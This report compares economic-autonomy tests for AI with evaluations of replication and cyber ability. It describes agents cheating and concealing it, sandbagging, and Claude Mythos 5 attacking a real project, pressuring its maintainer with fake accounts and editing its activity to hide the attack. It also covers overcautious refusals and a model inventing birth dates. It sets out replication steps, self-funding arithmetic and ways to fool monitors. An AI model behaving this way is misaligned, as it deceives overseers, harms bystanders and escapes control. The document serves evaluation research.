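Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1 percent, but its margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the top and bottom scores is too large for any plausible error to explain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

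Even a low rate of cheating adds up over a long test. An agent that does 100 tasks, each with an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1 percent per task, the chance is over 98 percent. Real business tasks may be less tempting than Gray Swan's scenarios, or more tempting when money is running out. Either way, a tester can't assume that a months-long run was honest just because the model usually is.

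Test designers can easily forbid cheating in the instructions, but this only partly works. Kouremetis (2026) tested this on 22 models doing cybersecurity tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. Strict rules and a threat of automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under the rules.

Asking the models afterwards whether they cheated doesn't solve the problem either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks, and that all of them cheated and most would not admit it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the problem may grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

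Cheating can also spread between agents, which is a problem for any test that lets a team of them run a business. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still did. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a successful cheat, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not.

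Disqualifying one dishonest run is not enough if agents in the other runs can read its notes. Giving every run its own records solves this, but it also stops agents from learning from each other's honest successes, as the branches of a real company would. The test may therefore understate what a large team of agents could achieve.

### Help that the accounts leave out

An honest business can look more autonomous than it is if other people pay its costs or do its work. One Hackaday reader predicted that most people would cheat on Suleyman's test by having a human carry out the AI's instructions. An AI that chooses a product while its owner calls the factory, calms angry customers and fixes the website shows good judgement but not much autonomy.

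Human help is hard to rule out because competent managers get help from other people too. During Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour experiment, a bot check stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from posting about its app on a patients' forum, so it asked the founder of the patients' group to post for it, and he agreed. Finding a stranger who will help is a business skill, but the same help from an employee of the developer would have been a subsidy. A reasonable rule is to allow any help that the AI obtains for itself from people with no stake in the result, and to record all other help.

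Tools are a less obvious form of help. Anthropic thinks a lack of proper tools probably held Claude back in the first phase of Project Vend, so the better results of the second phase reflect both the model and the software that people built around it. Counting that software is fair if anyone who uses the model will get it too, but misleading if the developer built it specially for the test.

Free computing power can hide even larger costs. Each agent in Bottleneck Labs' second experiment used about $133 worth a day. At that rate, one agent would use about $24,000 worth in six months, and a developer that assigned 100 agents to one business would spend $2.4 million to help it make $1 million.

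A shop that advertises itself as the work of a well-known AI also gets free press coverage, and some people will buy something there just to tell their friends about it. The Stockholm café shows how quickly such customers can disappear. A tester could give the business an unknown name and delay publicity until the end of the run. Some novelty sales would remain, because the AI would still have to tell customers that it is an AI where the law requires this.

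The best general remedy is to have an independent auditor charge the AI market prices for everything it uses. Suppose an AI turns $100,000 into $1 million, a gain of $900,000. The auditor finds that it used $300,000 of free computing and 1,000 hours of engineers' time worth $100 an hour, and that $250,000 of the profit came from people who had read about the experiment. The adjusted gain is $250,000, which is still a profit but not enough to pass the test.

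An audit like this makes sense for a $1 million test, but its cost could easily exceed the capital of a business that has only $1,000. A cheaper first step is to label figures clearly. For example, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists more than $14,000 in sales from seven real vending machines, marked "(not profits)".

### Failing on purpose

A developer that wants to attract investors has a reason to make its AI pass. But if passing would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, it also has a reason to make the AI fail, which is much easier. It can skip the test, give the agent poor tools, or train the model to decline this kind of work.

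Such training may be innocent. A developer might teach a model not to accept contracts on people's behalf because it worries about lawsuits, and the model would then struggle to run a business. GPT-6.2 Astra's caution made it struggle in the same way in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whatever the reason for it. An outsider who sees only the failed test can't tell whether the developer was being careful, gaming the result or both.

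Developers can also weaken a model selectively without telling users. A blog post, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, accuses Anthropic of doing this to Fable 5. The accusation comes from an annoyed customer and does not concern economic tests. But users would struggle to tell a model weakened for some kinds of work from one that was bad at them.

The best remedy is to have outsiders run the test on a fixed schedule, with the best tools available. They should use a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse requests, and give it some extra training in running a business. This is expensive, and the developer would have to give outsiders access to one of its most sensitive systems. A model that refuses nothing is also more dangerous in a real market, so this part of the test would have to be simulated.

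The model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this, it would need to recognise the test, predict a bad consequence from passing, and hide its ability to avoid that consequence. Models have done this in simple experiments. In 2024, Apollo Research found that some models deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove their abilities. These results don't show that sandbagging is common, and there is little sign of it in business trials so far.

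Models often notice that they are being tested, and this can change their behaviour in ways that raise or lower their scores. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", which would have raised its score. Fable 5.2 also recognised the simulation but became too cautious, which probably lowered its score. Neither model seems to have been trying to fail, but their results are not a reliable guide to how they would run a real shop.

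Sandbagging would be particularly hard to spot in a business test because many shopkeepers honestly make the same mistakes a model might make on purpose, such as ordering too many umbrellas before a dry month. People are more likely to be suspicious when a model that can do advanced mathematics gets simple sums wrong.

A tester can look for signs of deliberate underperformance by testing the component skills separately. If a model keeps perfect accounts for an imaginary client but loses track of ten invoices in its own shop, the tester has reason to investigate. Extra training on examples of good work can also expose a hidden ability, because a model that already has the skill may improve suspiciously fast. Both methods take time and will raise false alarms, since honest models can also perform unevenly.

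## How do these tests compare with evaluations of autonomous replication?

One reason to care whether an AI can earn money is that it might pay for its own computers and copy itself beyond anyone's control. Since 2023, researchers have tested for this more directly by evaluating autonomous replication, which is an AI's ability to obtain resources, set up copies of itself and keep them running without human help. Most of these evaluations treat getting money as one ability among several, and some recent results suggest that an AI could replicate without money.

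### The first replication tests

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces the idea to July 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed it under its earlier name, ARC Evals. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, METR's report from that year, lists four things that an AI must be able to do on its own:

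1. Make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.
2. Use money or other resources to get more computing power.
3. Install itself on new systems and improve itself.
4. Recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

METR's definition treats stolen money and honest income alike. It also doesn't require the AI to escape from its developer, because someone might leak or steal the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and then the AI wouldn't need to escape.

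METR combined GPT-4 and Claude models with tools to make four agents, and gave each 12 tasks. The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on four simple tasks such as finding a password in a file system or making a phone call. They failed at harder tasks, such as installing another language model on a rented server. In a simulated phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part, one agent researched a different person with the same name.

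None of the 12 tasks required an agent to earn money, although that comes first in the definition. The closest task was setting up a Bitcoin wallet that could receive payments, and no agent finished it.

METR deliberately picked tasks that it considered easier than replication. An agent that failed most of them was therefore very unlikely to be able to replicate, but one that passed them all might still be unable to. This makes the test useful for ruling out danger. An economic test can't rule out danger this way, because an AI that can't run a shop may still be able to commit fraud or use computers without paying for them.

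### RepliBench

Two years later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more systematic approach. AISI's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, divides replication into four abilities:

- **Obtaining weights:** getting a copy of its own weights out of the system that holds them.
- **Obtaining resources:** getting the money or computing power that new copies need.
- **Replicating onto computers:** setting up working copies on other machines.
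- **Persistence:** keeping access to those machines and staying outside human control.

The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI tested seven models and published detailed results for the best five. The top model scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks.

These scores overstate how reliably a model completes the tasks, because it had ten attempts at each and needed to succeed only once. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7 percent of attempts has a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

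The results for obtaining resources have little to do with running a business, because no task involved finding a product and selling it at a profit. Models were good at ordering computing power through a provider's website and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, although AISI expected later models to do much better.

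AISI concluded that the models of early 2025 posed no immediate threat of autonomous replication, but saw a clear upward trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports that on 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 percent.

Models were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at setting up copies and keeping access to them. AISI still thought the models would probably fail in the real world, where an AI has to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60 percent chance of getting through each of four stages would get through all of them only 13 percent of the time. AISI also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

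Getting money looks like the easy part in these results only because AISI tested it in simulation. Even the much newer models in Andon Labs' contest lost money when they dealt with real customers.

### From separate steps to a whole replication

*RepliBench* tests the steps of replication separately, and AISI does not claim that a model that can do each step could also combine them. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* makes a similar point about METR's 12 tasks and considers only three of them related to self-replication. Evaluators can instead have the AI attempt the whole process in a closed environment.

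The most worrying results of this kind come from *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic. The paper reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Smaller models, with up to 30 billion parameters, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Small models matter because they can run on cheap hardware. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of device tested. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

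Across the field, it is hard to know how much we can learn from simplified tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that might help an AI escape human control. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it found on the subject had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication, and covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't count against Zhou and Freeman's newer results. But none of the 19 studies came close to real-world conditions, and Zhou and Freeman's tests are simplified too.

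An AI that can replicate itself may not be inclined to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a set-up that could provide evidence about both ability and inclination. An agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process repeatedly shuts down parts of the service, and the researchers check whether the agent copies itself in response.

### When could an agent pay its own way?

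Replication evaluations rarely examine whether the copies could afford to keep running. The self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues describe would have to. Their paper sets out four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | End the program or withdraw its access |
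| 2. Self-funding | Controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs | Shut down its host or its account |
| 3. Replicating | Starts new copies on other hosts without help | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also changes its strategies and code when conditions change | No single organisation could |

An agent reaches level 2 when it meets the break-even condition:

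expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

All of these are totals over the same period, such as a day. Inference is the cost of running the AI model, tools are paid outside services, cloud is rented servers and storage, transactions are payment fees, and retries are the cost of work wasted on failures. The list leaves out advertising, which was a large expense in Andon Labs' contest.

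Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and operating costs together, so a rough estimate has to combine different experiments. The 15 businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench* took in an average of $55 each in 77 hours, or about $17 a day. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' three-day run each used about $133 worth of model calls a day. An agent with that revenue and those costs would cover about 13 percent of its inference bill and have nothing left for other operating costs.

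Combining these figures is crude because the two experiments used different models and instructions. Most of the revenue came from Claude Fable 5.2, whose businesses each took in about $44 a day, enough to cover a third of the bill. Developers may also charge more or less for model calls than the computing costs them.

A different choice of figures reverses the result. Qu and colleagues mention a system, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $24 a day. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. If MiniMax M2.5 could earn as much as that agent, which nobody has shown, about $5 a day would remain after inference costs.

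Breaking even is not enough to pay for copies, however. An agent also has to save up for a new copy before somebody shuts it down. For agents that buy their computing power, Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence, that new copies outpace shutdowns, roughly means:

daily profit per copy × average life of a copy in days > cost of starting a new copy

Suppose a copy makes $5 a day after all its costs, and a new copy costs $500 to start. Each copy would have to survive for an average of 100 days to pay for its replacement. If hosting companies removed copies within a month, the population would shrink. If each copy made $50 a day instead, it would need to survive for only ten days. A test that reports only whether an agent broke even would give both agents the same result.

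Who holds the money matters too. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which all the copies share a wallet with the developer, who could shut them down by withdrawing the funds. In another, each copy has its own wallet and nobody can cut off its funds. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to come first, because they let the developer profit from the copies.

### Stolen money and borrowed computers

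An agent can meet the break-even condition with illegal revenue. In November 2024, METR published an analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents multiply outside human control, and estimated that agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year from 5 percent of one type of email fraud. At $133 a day, an agent costs about $49,000 a year to run, so even $200 million a year would pay for about 4,000 agents. These agents could support themselves without passing any test that counts only legal profit.

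The estimate shows that the criminal market is large enough, but not that an AI could capture a share of it. Five percent is a lot to take from skilled criminals, and banks and police would try to recover the money. But an AI might need much less, since a population of 100 agents would need about $5 million a year at the same cost per agent.

An AI that runs on other people's devices would hardly need money. Zhou and Freeman are concerned about a small model that spreads across internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, whose owners would unknowingly pay for the electricity. They expect it to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double, but it could not be shut down from a central point. If the number doubled every five days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about 1,000 in 50 days. An earnings test would not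 detect the ability to spread this way, because the AI never has to earn anything.

### What METR examines instead

METR has since given the replication threshold a lower priority. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in the same direction. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that past versions of their safety frameworks tracked replication as an ability requiring safeguards. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sets a broader aim of assessing the near-term risk that the AI industry loses control of its most advanced systems. It also combines METR's work on autonomy and the automation of AI research.

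There is a good argument for this broader approach. Replication tests are designed around an AI that starts out alone on the internet and has to find money and computers. But the most capable models work inside AI companies, often before anyone else can use them, and already have access to powerful computers. An AI in that position could cause harm without earning money or leaving the company's computers.

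METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the organisation's first Frontier Risk Report. In early 2026, METR studied whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

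METR found that agents could finish some software projects that take experts weeks, but were weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. But METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled some monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately, however, and the models of the time did most of their hard thinking in writing.

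METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

This approach considers how closely a company monitors its AI agents, which both economic tests and ordinary replication tests leave out. The same AI can be a serious risk at a company that never reads its agents' reasoning and a minor one at a company that does, yet its bank balance or benchmark score would be identical at both. The drawback is that METR needed confidential information and access to unreleased models, which a company can refuse to provide, whereas anyone with $1,000 and a subscription can run a small business test.

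### The two kinds of test side by side

| | Economic autonomy tests | Replication evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | Indirect, since harmless businesses also make money | Closer, since people may be unable to stop the copies |
| Realism | High if the customers and money are real | Low, since most tasks are simplified or simulated |
| Cost | Months of supervision and up to $100,000 in capital per run | Mostly computing and the work of designing the tasks |
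| Safety of testing | Strangers may receive spam, lies or false bills | Fairly safe in a closed environment, unacceptable outside one |
| Warning time | Short, because a pass comes after months of live operation | Longer, because scores rise before the full ability appears |
| Gaming | Luck, fraud and hidden help can produce a pass | Refusals and skipped steps can hide an ability |

Replication is closer to harm than profit is, but it isn't harmful in itself. AISI thinks a replicating AI might be only a minor annoyance, like a particularly malignant spam bot, or might carry out costly cyberattacks. Replication is more serious than most misbehaviour because it may be hard to reverse. A court can close a harmful shop much more easily than it can shut down a thousand copies of a program in 40 countries.

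Economic tests are clearly more realistic than replication tests. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly, since nobody should release a self-replicating AI on the internet to see whether it survives. Testers can, however, let an AI run a real shop and see how it deals with real suppliers and customers, though replication may not require the ability to run a shop.

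Real-world access also makes a test risky. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most testing after it had restricted internet access and started monitoring runs in real time. Evaluators can monitor real business tests in the same way, but those tests need internet access.

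Replication evaluations are easier to repeat. AISI gives each model ten attempts at each task, so it can distinguish reliable ability from luck. Ten runs of Suleyman's test would tie up $1 million for several months.

Results from autumn 2026 show that the two kinds of test can give very different indications of danger. In October, Zhou and Freeman reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. In the first days of December, all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' contest lost money. A government waiting for an AI to pass an economic test would have seen no reason to act, while one relying on replication tests would already have been worried. That worry may have been premature, because success in a simplified test doesn't show that an AI could survive outside it.

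The two kinds of test also fail in different ways. A model is unlikely to replicate itself by luck, and a tester can check whether the new copy works. The bigger problem is that models sometimes don't try. During *RepliBench*, some claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, some refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, and some skipped steps that seemed unethical. METR dealt with refusals in 2023 by overriding them. In one phishing attempt, human overseers replaced ten refusals, about 6 percent of the agent's actions, with statements that it would go ahead. This was acceptable because the overseers intercepted the emails, but it would be much harder to justify in an economic test if the agent were refusing to mislead a paying customer.

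AISI also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for models reasoning about underperforming on purpose, and found none. This is reassuring about those models, although the monitor could have missed a model that did not write its reasoning down.

### Does an AI have to earn a living to replicate?

The evidence so far suggests that an AI doesn't need to earn money to keep running. It might use stolen money, run on other people's devices without their knowledge, or stay on the computers of the company that built it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* also considers people who deliberately release self-replicating agents, and such a person could pay the initial running costs.

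A defender of economic tests could reply that none of these arrangements is likely to last. Fraud victims call their banks, people throw away old televisions, companies investigate unusual activity and sponsors lose interest. Nobody has a commercial reason to remove an AI that sells a useful service and pays its hosting company on time. Honest income might therefore extend the average life of a copy, which the condition for persistence depends on. On this view, a population of copies doesn't need economic autonomy to get started, but economic autonomy may help it survive for years.

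This is plausible, and it makes an earnings test relevant to how large and durable a rogue population could become. But it only weakly supports using the test as an alarm. A population that lasted three weeks could still do serious damage, and new copies could keep replacing the ones people removed. Honest income would also protect agents less if hosting companies had to verify who was responsible for each one.

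Covering its own costs is not enough for an agent to replicate either. A self-funding agent may depend on the company behind its model as well as on its host. The agents in Andon Labs' contest ran on models whose weights are not public. Such an agent could use its profits to start more agents on the same model, but the developer could cut them all off at once. To become independent of the developer, the agent would have to obtain the weights, which is one of the abilities *RepliBench* tests, or switch to a model that anyone can download.

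The models most likely to pass an economic test are therefore not currently the ones that could replicate most easily. But AISI's trends report put the best freely available models four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. If that still holds, once a proprietary model could reliably support itself, governments and hosting companies would have less than a year to prepare for an equally capable model that anybody could download, copy and leave running.

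## Can an AI be dangerous without earning a living, or earn one without being dangerous?

Between 10 and 13 November 2026, AISI tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network, and the model succeeded in all 12 runs. On 30 November, it started five businesses in Andon Labs' contest and made no sales. This is a false fail, in which a dangerous system does not meet the threshold. Harmless systems can also meet the threshold, which is a false pass. Simple trading programs, for example, made large profits long before anyone considered them dangerous.

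### Breaking into a network for $168

AISI spent five months building the network, which it calls Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

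The $447 that GPT-6.2 Astra spent in Andon Labs' contest would have paid for two break-ins at the median cost, with $111 left over.

The two results are not perfectly comparable. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop people from using the model for hacking, and a real company may be harder to attack than a simulated one. GPT-6.2 Astra also did badly in business partly because it was so cautious, but that caution would not protect against someone who stole the model and removed its safeguards.

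An AI that is good at hacking could also earn money illegally, which a test of legal profit would not measure. Suppose each break-in costs $168 in computing and one victim in 50 pays a $10,000 ransom. The agent would then earn an average of $200 per break-in, enough to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent whose goal is steady revenue may turn to crime if it finds crime more profitable. They expect safety training to make this less likely but not to rule it out.

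### An attack on a real software project

The unauthorised attacks during AISI's tests in July 2026 show that a model can try to harm people without anyone asking it to. The agents' task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

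When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, AISI said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. The test itself partly caused them, because in some runs an error in the instructions led the model to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had all the information it needed.

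*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

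A business test might not reveal whether an agent would act dishonestly. The agent might run a shop honestly for months because honest methods were working, then behave very differently on a task it couldn't complete honestly. Asking the agent what it would do is not a reliable substitute for watching what it does.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, that model led the Remote Labor Index with a score of only 4.2 percent.

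### Criminals don't need an AI that can run a business

All of these attacks happened in tests, but criminals use AI too. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using AI agents that security professionals designed to test their own organisations' defences. The agents run on cheap open models or illegally resold access, and they work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers.

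The agents are not especially skilled hackers. The NCSC says they exploit familiar weaknesses and are easy to detect for now, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The rise in attacks is therefore good evidence that AI can do harm without extraordinary abilities. The criminal chooses the victim, pays for the computing and collects the money, so the AI doesn't need to be able to earn a living.

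Defenders of economic tests could reasonably argue that an AI that fails in business is also less likely to cause harms that require months of planning. An AI that forgets its own attendance policy, as Luna did in San Francisco, would probably struggle to run a secret campaign for a year. But failure in business is little evidence that an AI couldn't carry out a break-in that takes 15 hours.

### Is a famous proof a danger sign?

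On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several proof-checkers.

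This followed six months of rapid progress. OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. Even so, superforecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous group that includes Navier-Stokes and Riemann, would be solved by the end of the year. Ten days after Alpöge's announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 started five businesses that all lost money.

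Profit is clearly a poor measure of intelligence, but it is less clear that an AI that can prove theorems is dangerous. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared a proof of it to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the problem famous among AI researchers in 2014 by imagining an AI that converts the solar system into computers to solve it.

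In Bostrom's story, however, the danger comes from an AI that pursues its goal without limit and has the power to do so. Alpöge got his proof without anything like that happening. Williams also suggests that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. One reason to think so is that an AI can use a proof-checker to find exactly which steps are wrong, whereas a shop owner may wait months to learn that a product was a bad idea.

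The proof is more worrying as a sign that AI could speed up AI research. Williams says that solving such a problem seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable, but that nobody knows whether faster progress will follow.

### Failing because of the law

An AI may also fail an economic test because the law prevents it from trading in its own name. Before opening an account for a person, a US bank has to collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank generally has to identify a human who controls it and anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it. These rules are meant to prevent money laundering, but they also exclude an AI that has no human to open an account for it.

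Contracts are less of an obstacle. An AI can't be a party to a contract because it isn't a legal person, but it can make one on behalf of somebody who is. Most US states have adopted a 1999 model law that lets two computer programs form a binding contract for their owners even if no human reviewed the terms.

Some lawyers think that an AI could get around the problem by controlling a company. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern described how this might work in the US:

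1. A person sets up a limited liability company, whose owners are called members.
2. The person writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person leaves, so the company has no members.
4. The program now controls a company that can own property, sign contracts and go to court.

The main objection is that, under a model law many states have used, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, and that two such companies could also own each other. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, doubts that courts would accept this reading. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thinks such companies are possible and worries that they would be especially useful to criminals. Even if Bayern is right, a bank would still want to know which human controls the company.

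An AI could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues note that OpenRouter, which sells access to AI models, accepts cryptocurrency, and that new payment systems such as x402 could let agents pay for services without human involvement. But the AI could then deal only with customers and suppliers who use such systems.

These barriers make economic tests worse at detecting danger because they stop honest AIs more effectively than dishonest ones. An AI that refuses to lie about its identity can't open an account, but one willing to use a stolen passport might. In Andon Labs' contest, Gemini 4 Neon invented birth dates for sign-up forms and Claude Fable 5.2 would not. A tester can reduce this bias by providing a human who gives no advice but signs anything legal the AI asks them to sign.

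An AI that earns money might be safer if it had legal status. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited form of legal personality that would allow a court to fine an agent or require it to carry insurance. They warn that developers might use this to escape blame, so they would keep developers liable and let authorities freeze the agent's funds. A court can freeze a bank account much more easily than a cryptocurrency wallet that only the AI controls.

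### Large profits from narrow programs

In 2014, the trading firm Virtu Financial disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days between 2009 and 2013. It made about $182 million in profit in 2013 with about 150 employees. Its programs traded shares and other assets at high speed, earning a tiny amount on each trade from the difference between the buying and selling prices.

A program does not have to be intelligent to earn a living, because a very small advantage is enough if it trades often. Suppose it makes a million independent trades a day, each with a 51 percent chance of gaining $1 and a 49 percent chance of losing $1. Its average profit is $20,000 a day, with a standard deviation of about $1,000. A losing day would have to be 20 standard deviations below average, which would practically never happen.

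Repeating a test therefore excludes gamblers but not trading programs, which can pass again and again. Suleyman's 2026 wording does not exclude trading programs either. However, a copy of Virtu's software with $100,000 might not earn much, because high-speed trading also requires expensive connections to exchanges.

Testers could disagree about whether an automated trading program works with little human help. Each trade takes a fraction of a second, so nobody could approve them individually, but engineers build the program and keep it running. It would count as autonomous only if the tester considered just the day-to-day decisions and left out the engineers' work.

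Trading programs can cause harm. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. But the program could not resist being switched off, copy itself or do anything except trade, and Knight bore most of the loss.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, is a more recent example. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. It later became a millionaire, at least on paper, after a joke cryptocurrency it had promoted rose sharply in price. This shows that a chatbot can attract attention, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot can plan or run a company. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies, and could lose it if a platform changed its rules.

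However, a narrow source of income could support a much more general agent. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't have to be good at every kind of business to fund itself, because one profitable niche is enough. A trading program that is harmless on its own would be more worrying if it funded an agent that could also hack and replicate. So a tester who finds a program that makes money in one niche should ask who or what can spend the profits.

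### Which comes first, profit or danger?

In 2026, dangerous cyber abilities came well before success in business:

| 2026 | Cyber abilities and attacks | Work and business |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to a real system during a test | |
| February | | The best agent completes 4.2% of freelance projects |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company | Mona's café opens in Stockholm and later loses money |
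| July | Claude Mythos 5 attacks a real software project | The best agent completes 15.8% of freelance projects |
| September | AI-assisted attacks begin to rise in the UK | Luna's shop in San Francisco is still losing money |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into Zero Energy in all 12 runs | The best agent completes 41.3% of freelance projects |
| December | | All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' contest have lost money |

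Economic success will probably lag behind ability. Customers want evidence that a seller is trustworthy, which a new seller doesn't have. Employers need work that is reliable every week, and they take time to change how they operate. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take years to earn its prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for one, the same sum as in Suleyman's test, but its rules require publication and then at least two years in which mathematicians can find mistakes. The institute could not pay for Alpöge's proof before late 2028.

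Competition could delay a pass even longer, because profit depends on being better than competitors. If a thousand other agents offered the energy reports that Claude Fable 5.2 sold for $79, the price might fall to a few dollars and none of them would make much money. AI systems could keep getting more capable, and therefore more dangerous, for years without becoming more profitable, because their competitors would be improving too.

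A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to respond before serious harm occurs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) dates its report on Claude Mythos Preview to April, about five months before AI-assisted attacks began to rise. Suleyman's test would have been much slower, since a six-month run that began in April 2026 would not produce a result until February 2027, after the wait for refunds and disputes.

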